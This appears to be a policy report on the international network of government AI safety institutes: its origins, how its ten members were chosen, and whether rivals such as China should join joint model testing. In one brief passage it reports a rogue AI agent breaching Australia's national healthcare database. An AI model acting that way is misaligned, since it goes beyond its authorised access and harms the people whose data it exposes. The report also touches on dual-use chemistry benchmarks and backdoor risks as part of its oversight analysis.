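# How governments choose partners for joint AI safety testing, and what membership says about trust

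## AI safety institutes and their international network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Since November 2024, nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union have run a network in which their institutes compare testing methods, write guidance and occasionally test the same AI models together. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In this report, "the Network" refers to it under either name.

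Membership in the Network is public, but outsiders can rarely check whether a government or its testers deserve trust, so they may treat membership as a sign of trustworthiness. How reliable that sign is depends on what the institutes do, how much the Network requires of them, and how governments choose their partners.

### What the institutes do

Britain's AI safety institute was the world's first, according to a UK government press release of May 2024, and dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Within months, the United States, Japan and Singapore had founded their own institutes, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted at the time.

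The British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

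The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an early diplomatic text published by the UK government, describes these bodies as public or government-backed institutions that facilitate research, testing "and/or" guidance. A body can therefore fit the description without ever having tested a model. Guidance alone is a substantial job. For example, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, has a June 2025 mandate to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. This advisory role carries no power to keep a product off the market.

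### Evaluations, and why testers want to see a model early

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US institute. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone intending harm. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level yet reached. On capability, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67% accurate. On safeguards, Scale found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

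A test score means little unless readers know how the test was run. In February 2026 UK AISI set out what the Network's members agree on in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before building or running a test. They then have to choose whether to measure the best the model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. To find its best performance, a process called elicitation, testers rework the prompts, adjust the model's settings and may build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools or work through a long task. Afterwards, evaluators read transcripts to catch faults in the test, estimate the uncertainty in the result and report enough of the method for others to repeat it.

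Two competent teams can make different choices at each of these steps and get different scores for the same model. The Network's first joint test, in 2024, drew attention to how much small differences in method can affect the results.

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before its developer releases it. Testers want it mainly because the developer can still repair the model, restrict it or hold it back if an evaluation shows that it gives real help with a chemical weapon or that a simple trick defeats its safeguards. If testers find the same problem after release, users already have the model. If the developer has published the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, nobody can recall the copies.

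Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, told other leaders in October 2026 that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from their developers, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (*Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). If so, the public has to rely largely on developers' claims. An institute with early access can check those claims before the developer decides whether to release the model.

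Even with early access, a tester who sees only the bare model may miss problems in the finished product, which surrounds the model with tools, data and filters. UK AISI reports that members agree evaluators should test whole systems but have not yet agreed how. Developers also have good reason to be selective about who gets access, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and a version with its safeguards removed is dangerous in the wrong hands.

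### Why governments test together

According to CNA, a rogue AI agent from the US developer OpenAI breached a national healthcare database in Australia in September 2026. Australian leaders said they were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses". But a company on another continent decides how to train and contain such an agent, so Australia can mostly act only after an incident. Such incidents are the clearest argument for cooperation because they show that a government can be exposed to a model it had no part in building or approving.

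Governments also differ greatly in their ability to find out what a model can do. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* (2026) that the risks cross borders and that the capacity to assess them "remains deeply uneven". Even well-equipped governments are short of money, people and time. The French institute, INESIA, has published advice for the Network on this problem. It recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and whether any result would change it, and that they begin with light tests before paying for deep ones. Sharing methods also saves resources, since an institute that can adopt a partner's test need not spend months building its own.

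Developers also have an interest in joint testing, because a company that sells in ten markets could otherwise face ten tests in the weeks before a launch, each with its own scoring rules and perhaps its own verdict. When the US government launched the Network, it said it wanted to avoid a "patchwork of global governance" and that members could harmonise their approaches and duplicate less work (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, 2024). In November 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. The declaration commits policy makers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The companies' decision to sign is consistent with a preference for one set of tests over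 many, but doesn't prove that this was their motive.

Partners can test AI systems together without being friends or giving up their national interests. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions. This makes CAISI sound more like a delegation to a standards committee than a research partner, though the Network probably has something of both.

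### From Seoul to San Francisco

Institutes had begun forming bilateral partnerships before the Network existed. In April 2024, for example, the EU and the United States announced that the AI Office and the US institute would work together on tools for evaluating AI models. Governments moved towards a larger group at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, they undertook to promote cooperation on safety research by "nurturing networks" between their institutes. Ten countries and the EU signed the Statement of Intent, which is an annex to the declaration. The signatories included Germany and Italy, which did not become founding members of the Network, but not Kenya, which did.

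The Seoul Statement is short and noncommittal. Its signatories "articulate our shared ambition" to develop an international network "among key partners", but don't say who those partners are or how to become one. The steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations "where appropriate". The signatories also mention monitoring harms and incidents, setting up shared technical resources and promoting research security. Before the network's first meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement defines no specific goals or mechanisms for collaboration. The statement also doesn't mention testing before release, and its description of the institutes' work refers to "commercially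 and publicly available" systems.

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as the first chair. All ten initial members agreed to a mission statement with four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems;
- testing, meaning the development of best practices for evaluating models;
- guidance, meaning common approaches to matters such as how to interpret test results;
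- inclusion, meaning the sharing of information and benefits with countries at all stages of development.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes keeps the qualifiers from Seoul. Members plan to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate" and to pursue all four areas "in line with our mandates". Such phrases are routine in diplomacy, and there are decent reasons for them here. A set of test questions about nerve agents should not circulate freely, and an institute may owe a developer confidentiality. But the wording also lets each member decide what is appropriate. A member that shares very little has broken no promise, so an outsider cannot tell from the mission statement alone how much any two members share with each other.

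Much of the launch concerned practical work on synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), the testing of foundation models and risk assessment. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, including $1.8 million a year from South Korea and $3.8 million from the US aid agency, USAID. Members also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have. Reproducibility, which means that another team should be able to get the same result, is perhaps the most demanding. Plans for running the Network were less advanced, and NIST said that members would discuss governance, structure and the frequency of meetings at the launch.

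### A new name and a coordinator

Thirteen months later, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They confirmed the new name, which drops the word "safety", and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025), describes the change as a re-focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

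The network's focus does seem to have changed. Research on synthetic content was a headline item at the San Francisco meeting, while the list of agreed points that followed the San Diego meeting covers only how to run and report evaluations. The list still includes the aim of inclusion, but more narrowly, as advice to test models across languages and cultures.

The coordinator's powers look modest. The UK government says the role involves "helping shape" rigorous approaches to measurement. UK AISI describes it as a role for 2026 and adds the task of turning shared lessons into detailed documents. Neither explains how the Network picks a coordinator or what happens after 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the Network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". In context he meant the public's trust in AI, which good evaluation methods could increase while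 doing little for governments' trust in one another.

The members met again in July 2026, in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Companies and civil society groups also attended. At about the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed its first best-practice document, on automated evaluation of large language models. According to UK AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next agree on further best practices, with a focus on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions.

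As of early December 2026, the Network appears to have last met in Seoul, and its status appears unchanged. Diplomacy on AI safety sped up that autumn, but mostly outside the Network. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Paris Declaration recognises the role the Network "can play" in making evaluation results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. Its nine signatories include four Network members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK), but not the United States.

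### What the Network cannot do

The Network is based on statements of intention rather than a treaty, so a member can ignore its guidance without breaching any obligation. It also has no regulatory power, so it cannot license a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Any member that can do these things gets that power from its own law.

Membership of the Network also does not give institutes a right to access models. Developers grant that access, and permission for one institute does not extend to the others. In September 2026 more than 20 leaders signed a call for the control of frontier models, which asked for mandatory pre-deployment testing with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the President of the European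 Commission, all representing Network members. Their request suggests that governments want access that membership does not provide. The developers who signed in Paris two months later promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements.

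## How the ten members were chosen

The US government announced the Network's ten members in September 2024, two months before the launch, and the membership has not changed since. Neither the US government nor the Network appears to have published selection criteria. The best evidence of how members were chosen is therefore how the list compares with the list of governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network.

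### From eleven signatories to ten members

Nine of the eleven parties to the Seoul Statement of Intent became founding members in their own right; Germany and Italy did not. The tenth founder, Kenya, had not signed the statement.

Between May and September it was unclear who had launched the Network. The UK government presented the Seoul Statement as an agreement by all eleven parties to launch a network of publicly backed institutions "similar to" Britain's, while the US government traced the launch to an announcement at the same summit by Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. Germany and Italy had good reason to think they were members if the British account was right, but under the American one a signature may have been little more than an expression of interest, and Washington could still decide whom to invite. CSIS seems to have understood it as the Americans did. Shortly before the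 first meeting, it described Germany and Italy as having been "potential members" and wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage. There is no evidence that the Network had a fixed number of seats, although "instead" implies that Kenya replaced them.

Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, named the ten on 18 September 2024 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The United States also hosted and chaired the first meeting, so it probably had a large say in who joined. The public record does not show whether other governments proposed or objected to anyone.

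The reasons in the announcement are very general. Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", and her department added that all members had "expressed a shared ambition to advance the science of AI safety". Germany and Italy had expressed the same ambition in writing four months earlier, so it cannot explain why Kenya was chosen and they were not. The department gave no separate reason for including Kenya.

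The ten differed a good deal in what they brought to the first meeting:

| Member | Signed at Seoul | Institute at the launch | Home to a frontier developer | Institute's present name and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | No | Australian AI Safety Institute, created after the launch |
| Canada | Yes | In preparation | No | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, active |
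| European Union | Yes | Yes, the AI Office | Arguably (Mistral AI, in France) | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| France | Yes | No, but an evaluation programme was in preparation | Arguably (Mistral AI) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), active |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Japan AI Safety Institute, active |
| Kenya | No | No | No | No institute known |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Singapore AI Safety Institute, active |
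| South Korea | Yes | In preparation | No | Korean AI Safety Institute, active |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Partly (Google DeepMind) | AI Security Institute, Network Coordinator |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly CAISI |

The entries on developers involve some judgement. CSIS noted in 2024 that US companies made almost all the models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral AI builds large models in Paris, though they have generally trailed the best American ones. On a strict reading of "frontier", the United States is the only one of the ten that clearly has a frontier developer.

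### Joining without an institute

Half the founding members had a working institute, or something close to one, when the Network began. Canada and South Korea had announced theirs. France had no official institute, but its national measurement laboratory (LNE) and its computer science institute (Inria) had agreed in May 2024 to set up a programme for evaluating general-purpose models. Australia and Kenya had no institute.

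The official wording was broad enough to include them. The US invited experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Two months later, in its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as institutes and "government mandated offices" and called all of them "technical organisations".

Australia could meet that description through CSIRO, its national science agency. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, CSIRO was putting A$2.2 million (about US$1.4 million) a year into research on the risks of synthetic content. Australia has since created an institute. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* calls it "newly-created" and already uses the Network's current name, so the institute dates from around the end of 2025 or from 2026. It will monitor and test emerging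 AI capabilities and share information on risks and harms, and it has a cooperation agreement with UK AISI.

CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were on the way. On that view, the Network admitted some governments for what they were likely to build. France and Australia have since set up institutes, as CSIS expected. But for at least a year, Australia's membership showed that its government was interested in AI safety testing and gave very little indication of whether it could do any.

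### Kenya

Kenya fits the official wording least well. Its representative in San Francisco was Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy for technology, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. An envoy is a diplomat, so his office is hard to count as a scientific one.

There is no official explanation for Kenya's inclusion, but the most likely one is representation. The other founders were all wealthy, and none was African. The Seoul signatories had already said that they wanted the benefits of AI "shared equitably around the globe", a promise that would be awkward for a group of rich countries to make alone. In San Francisco the members went further and committed to engaging countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". That commitment is weaker evidence, because the members adopted it after Kenya had joined,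 and Kenya's presence may have shaped it.

Kenya may have been chosen over other African countries partly because of Thigo. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general appointed him to a 39-member advisory body on AI, where he was one of only six Africans, according to the policy journal InterMEDIA. Officials looking for an African government already known in AI diplomacy would have come across Kenya quickly. This explanation is plausible, but no official involved appears to have confirmed it.

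Kenya has stayed active in diplomacy but does not appear to have founded an institute. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, reported that Kenya led member states at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025 to adopt a resolution on AI governance. In July 2026 AISI wrote that the Network "brings together Institutes globally" and then listed Kenya among the countries, but this looks like a loose description and is poor evidence that a Kenyan institute exists.

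Kenya also represents a lot of countries for a single member. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that speakers at the launch of a separate research network for developing countries complained that these countries had too small a part in international work on AI safety. Kenya was the only one they could name as a member of the institutes' network. If the founders wanted Kenya for its perspective, one seat for a continent of more than fifty countries is a limited way to get it. A government chosen for its perspective may also be an excellent member without being able to test a frontier model.

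### Germany and Italy

Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, as Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* just before the launch. France is also in the EU but has its own seat, so Germany and Italy's lack of seats isn't fully explained by the EU's AI Office already speaking for member states and separate seats duplicating its work.

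Several things could explain the difference. France was preparing its evaluation programme. It was also about to host the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the US government described the San Francisco meeting as a step towards it, so leaving France out would have been strange. Being home to Mistral AI may have helped too. Any of these would be enough, and it is hard to tell from a single case which explanation is right.

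Perhaps nobody excluded Germany and Italy, and they did not want seats of their own. CSIS warned that international collaboration takes staff time and perhaps money. It also warned that few officials know enough about AI safety to take part, and that those who do are already busy with the G7, the OECD and the UN. A government in that position could sensibly leave the work to the EU.

Adan and colleagues saw some merit in this kind of arrangement. They thought it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute in order to join, and suggested that regional institutes could represent many countries. Germany and Italy are already represented in roughly this way, although no other region has an equivalent body in the Network. Kenya is a member and Germany is not, but it would be a mistake to read this as a sign that the founders trusted Germany less.

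### No published way in

When the Network launched, it had no formally stated procedure for deciding who was eligible, according to Adan and colleagues. They thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. If members agreed on an admission procedure in San Francisco or later, they do not seem to have published it. The mission statement has no entry criteria.

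No one has joined or left the Network. The UK government listed the same ten members when it announced the Network's new name in December 2025, and UK AISI listed them again in February and July 2026. Any larger figure in a secondary account conflicts with these official lists. The membership has not changed despite a new administration in Washington, a new name and a narrower programme of work, which suggests that staying requires little of members.

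The founders may have expected the group to grow. In 2024 the US government called the ten the "initial" members, which Adan and colleagues took as a hint of expansion. They made a reasonable case for adding members. Cyberattacks and biological weapons threaten countries both inside and outside the group, and new members could bring money, staff and legitimacy. Some countries with AI development close to the frontier, including China and the United Arab Emirates, were also missing. However, newcomers might have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, which would make it harder to work together on sensitive problems, and existing members might be reluctant to work with governments they regard as rivals. The British lists of 2025 and 2026 no longer include the word "initial", which is slight evidence that the members no longer see the group as the start of a larger one.

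The lack of an admission procedure also means that there are no applications, so no government has to turn another down. Adan and colleagues warned that once the Network formalised its structure, some governments might end up with a lower status than they had expected. These concerns could be why the members have not set a procedure, though it could equally be that nobody has found the time.

The Network has not published a standard for membership, so outsiders don't know what each member showed to get in. They know only that a government was on the list in September 2024, and there is no sign that anybody has reviewed the list since.

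### India, outside the Network

India is one of the world's largest markets for AI, but it is outside the Network. This may be because it does not yet have a working institute to send, though its absence alone does not establish the reason.

The Indian institute has been slow to arrive. The electronics and information technology ministry announced it in January 2025, according to Rudra Chaudhuri's October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. The ministry planned a "hub and spokes" design, in which a central body would work through companies and research institutions around the country. In May 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, the government advertised for a director. The duties in that advertisement, IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), include "finalisation of its scope of work", so the government had still not settled exactly what the institute would do. A second advertisement,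 IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), which closed on 21 September, was for someone to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design.

On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of the institute as still to be formally constituted, according to Ayush's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In November, Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reported that efforts to make the institute operational were underway.

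Shrivastava said that India's mission already had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI. But Chaudhuri wrote that no Indian body works solely on testing the models released to Indian users. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not yet produced any AI safety benchmarks.

Kenya and Australia joined the Network without institutes, so the lack of one does not by itself explain India's absence. India did not sign the Seoul Statement, but neither did Kenya. Any rule that admitted Kenya and excluded India must therefore have rested on something else, such as a preference for an African member or the state of relations with Washington in 2024. There may also have been no rule, and perhaps nobody asked India or India was not interested. There is no public record of an Indian application, an invitation or a refusal.

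Shrivastava complained in October that India should have a part in shaping AI safety rules, but he was talking about the dialogue between the United States and China. Chaudhuri thought that India already had a voice in most of the forums where standards were emerging, but worried that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". If he is right, India would gain more from a working institute than from a seat in the Network, although the institute might well lead to a seat.

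India's case should become more informative once its institute opens. If the Network then admits India fairly quickly, that will suggest that newcomers need an institute even though some founders did not. If India has a capable institute for several years and remains outside, capacity will look much less important to membership.

### Does any rule fit the whole list?

No simple rule explains the choice of all ten members. Requiring an institute would have left out Kenya and Australia, and on a strict reading Canada, France and South Korea too. Requiring a frontier developer would have left the United States with almost no partners. In December 2025 the UK government described the members as "representing major global economies", but that fits Kenya badly and would suit Germany, Italy or India better than several of the actual members. Raimondo's phrase "allies and like-minded partners" covers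 all ten and might help explain why China is missing, but it covers Germany and Italy equally well.

A signature at Seoul is the best single predictor of membership. All of the ten members except Kenya signed, though Germany and Italy also signed and are not members. But this mostly shifts the question to how the Seoul group was chosen. It consisted of the G7 countries and the EU, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The G7 dates from the 1970s, so a large part of the selection follows a diplomatic grouping much older than AI safety institutes.

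A rule written to match the existing list would be little help in predicting the eleventh member. One such rule takes the Seoul signatories, leaves out EU states with no evaluation programme of their own, and adds one African country. It fits the list perfectly, but only because of these exceptions, and the last is there only to include Kenya.

There was probably never such a rule. The founders started from a group of governments that were used to meeting one another, and the United States made a few changes, probably after talking to some of them. The starting group and the changes are documented. The US role is a fairly safe inference from who announced the list and who hosted the meeting. The motives for including Kenya, and for having the EU represent Germany and Italy, are guesses and will remain so unless someone involved explains them.

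## Shared values as a condition, and the case of China

Gina Raimondo's phrase for the Network's members, "allies and like-minded partners", can mean at least three things. Governments may be like-minded because they are democracies, because they expect to be on the same side in a conflict, or because they agree about what AI safety work is for. These often overlap, but not always. Singapore works closely with the US armed forces, but the same party has governed it since 1959. Two democracies can disagree about whether an AI safety institute should study biased hiring software or only weapons. A government that is neither democratic nor allied with Washington can still want to stop a terrorist from getting an AI model's help with a pathogen.

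That last possibility is why the meaning of "shared values" matters for China. China has some of the world's strongest AI developers and took part in the Bletchley summit in 2023, but it is not in the Network. If the phrase means democracy or alliance, nothing China could do about AI safety would qualify it. If it means common aims, China might already qualify, at least for some of the work.

### Why values might matter to testers

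An institute relies on its partners in ways it can't easily check. They have to keep secrets, such as the details of an unreleased model. They must not use test methods for attacks, because a good procedure for testing whether a model can break into a power company's network also gives an attacker a start on breaking in. And they have to report results honestly, even when a result embarrasses a company from their own country.

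Democracy seems to help most with honesty. Officials know that a journalist, an auditor or an opposition politician may find out if an institute hides a bad result. But this scrutiny works poorly for the results that matter most. An institute that finds a model useful for making nerve agents will keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Democracy does less to protect secrets, and it doesn't stop governments from attacking. The United States and Britain both publicly acknowledge that they run units for offensive cyber operations. Their partners can reasonably expect those units to target somebody else, but that is because relations are friendly and has little to do with elections.

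Alliance does better on secrecy and attack. Close allies have exchanged classified information for decades, so they have vetted staff, secure systems and some idea of how the other side behaves. But this record belongs mostly to intelligence agencies and armed forces, and a new institute full of machine-learning researchers doesn't inherit it. Allies also spy on one another. In 2013, reports emerged that the US had monitored Angela Merkel's phone. An alliance could also make reporting less honest if an institute is reluctant to publish an unflattering result about an ally's leading company.

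Agreement on aims is the sense of "shared values" most relevant to joint testing, since a partner that wants the same thing from a test has less reason to falsify the results. It is also the hardest to establish, because any government can sign a statement. In February 2025 about sixty governments, including China, France, Japan and Canada, signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, while the United States and Britain refused. Those signatures would be a weak reason for France to test models with China and not with Britain.

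How much common aims matter also depends on the task. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, thought like-minded governments were the right group for standards that reflect "risk appetite and values", such as the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. This seems right, because two institutes can agree on how often a model gives useful help to a poisoner and still disagree about how often is too often. Adan and colleagues also saw the acceptable level of risk as a question of values, so they wanted the Network to avoid it. The Network's agreed points so far cover only testing methods, so it needs less agreement on values than its founders' language suggests.

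### How democratic are the ten members?

Freedom House, a US organisation, rates countries' political rights and civil liberties each year and classes them as free, partly free or not free. In its 2025 edition, it rated seven of the Network's nine countries free, and Singapore and Kenya partly free. It doesn't rate the EU as a body, but it rated most EU states free and Hungary partly free.

The Economist Intelligence Unit's index is stricter. For 2024 it rated Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK as full democracies, France, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as flawed democracies, and Kenya as a "hybrid regime", between democracy and authoritarian rule. Of the two doubtful cases, it rated Singapore as more democratic than Kenya, while Freedom House gives Kenya a slightly better score.

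The Network's membership is therefore only loosely related to how democratic countries are. Germany and Italy score well on both indices but have no seats of their own. India has no seat either, though it is rated partly free on one index and a flawed democracy on the other, which is about as good as Singapore and better than Kenya, both members. The only rule that fits is that no member falls into the lowest category on either index, while China falls into it on both. But well over a hundred countries meet that standard, so it can't explain much about why these ten are members.

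Alliance with the United States fits the membership a little better. Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, and Canada, France and the UK belong to NATO. Singapore has no such treaty but lets American forces use its bases. President Biden designated Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" in June 2024, three months before his government announced the Network's members. This status makes it easier to buy American military equipment but doesn't commit the United States to defend Kenya. Still, the timing suggests that Washington was keen to strengthen ties with Kenya that summer, which may have helped Kenya get a seat. Alliance doesn't explain why Germany and Italy, which are both in NATO, have no seats of their own.

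### The Global Partnership on AI

The Network has no written values condition, but the Global Partnership on AI does. Fourteen countries and the EU founded the partnership in 2020 to support projects on responsible AI. Its members commit to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Under these principles, people who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept the principles as its basis.

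A government can read this condition and decide whether to accept it, while the Network offers nothing comparable. Still, the condition has not produced a very different group. Singapore and India were both founders. Kenya had not joined when it became a founding member of the Network, perhaps only because it had never applied.

The bigger difficulty is that the condition concerns what a government endorses. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted AI principles taken from the OECD's, with the reference to democratic values intact. China has therefore endorsed much the same text as the partnership's members, but it is not a member. Perhaps it has never wanted to join. If it did, the existing members would presumably ask whether its endorsement was sincere, and they would have to rely on their general view of the Chinese government, a judgement that outsiders can't inspect.

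### The case for keeping China out

Most of the worry is about what China might do with what it learned. Institutes that test for dangerous capabilities need specialist knowledge of weapons and computer networks, as well as skill at elicitation, and a rival could use both. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that existing members, particularly the United States, had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. The US also limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that it would continue to, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It would be odd to withhold the chips but share elicitation techniques that get more out of the models running on them.

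Even if China behaved perfectly well, its presence might also make the other members more guarded with one another. The British and Japanese institutes could trust each other completely and still say less with a Chinese official in the room. Developers could react in the same way. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

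A separate worry is whether Chinese institutes would report results honestly. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and an institute that found a leading domestic model unsafe might not be free to publish the result. There is little evidence either way, because Chinese institutes have not taken part in the Network's joint tests.

### The case for letting it in

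China is not in the Network, but people in member countries can still use its models, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of them for anyone to download and run. If Chinese developers have no part in shaping the Network's guidance on testing, they have little reason to follow it, and the guidance may then have no effect on a large share of the models that people in member countries use.

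Chinese researchers also have something to contribute. Adan and colleagues pointed to the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institution that built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. It also built SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Chinese and American researchers are also used to working together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, and has stayed ahead since. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors, so China has a large share of a fairly small amount of joint work.

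Fort compared possible groups of governments for setting AI safety standards. She rated the Seoul signatories high on expertise and responsiveness (keeping up with the technology) but low on legitimacy. She rated a group that included China high on expertise and medium on the other two, and a global body high on legitimacy and low on the rest. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that including China would make the group slower and its standards more widely accepted. Fort thought such a group would suit standards that build mutual trust and set a minimum, such as plans for responding to an AI incident.

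The balance between the two cases depends on what China would gain from membership. Members get no right to models or secrets, and China can already read the guidance that the Network publishes. The risk of secrets leaking through membership alone therefore looks fairly small. The better argument for exclusion is probably that China's presence would affect what the other members tell each other.

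### Associates, observers and a Chinese counterpart

Adan and colleagues proposed classes of membership partly to deal with this problem. As an associate, China could join working groups and use some shared resources but could not vote. The other members could then work with it where interests overlapped, without having to do so on matters such as human rights. The British government did something similar at Bletchley, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

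The Network could also admit particular Chinese institutions, or even individuals, as observers. Adan and colleagues suggested the Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs its own evaluations of AI models. They also mentioned the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both co-authors of a paper on extreme risks from AI. They thought fixed-term projects would be a good way to test this, since a failure would last only as long as the project.

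Chinese institutions may have little room to take part separately from their government. CAICT has none, because it belongs to the industry ministry. A university centre is more independent and would worry the existing members less as an observer, but it can't commit Chinese developers or officials to anything.

When Adan and her colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute. Since February 2025, it has presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition whose members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, as its counterpart to other countries' institutes. The association seems to exist mainly to represent China in international discussions, while its members do the technical work. That would probably be enough to meet the Seoul Statement's loose description of an institute, so the lack of a Chinese institute can no longer explain China's absence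 from the Network. There is no sign that the Network has taken up either the associate or the observer option, although it has let outsiders attend a meeting.

### What rivals can work on together

Whether to admit China is too broad a question, since some joint work is much riskier than other work. Bucknall and colleagues tried to separate the riskier work from the safer. They start by observing that rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology when it suited them. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This made sense because fewer accidents benefited both sides, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Later the two countries worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

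The paper weighs four risks of cooperating on AI safety research:

- The research might make AI systems more capable in general, including in harmful ways.
- It might help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It might expose other sensitive information, for example about a country's digital infrastructure.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

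The authors then apply these risks to four areas of work. Verification means methods for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are the tests themselves. The ratings are as follows:

| Area | More capable AI in general | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
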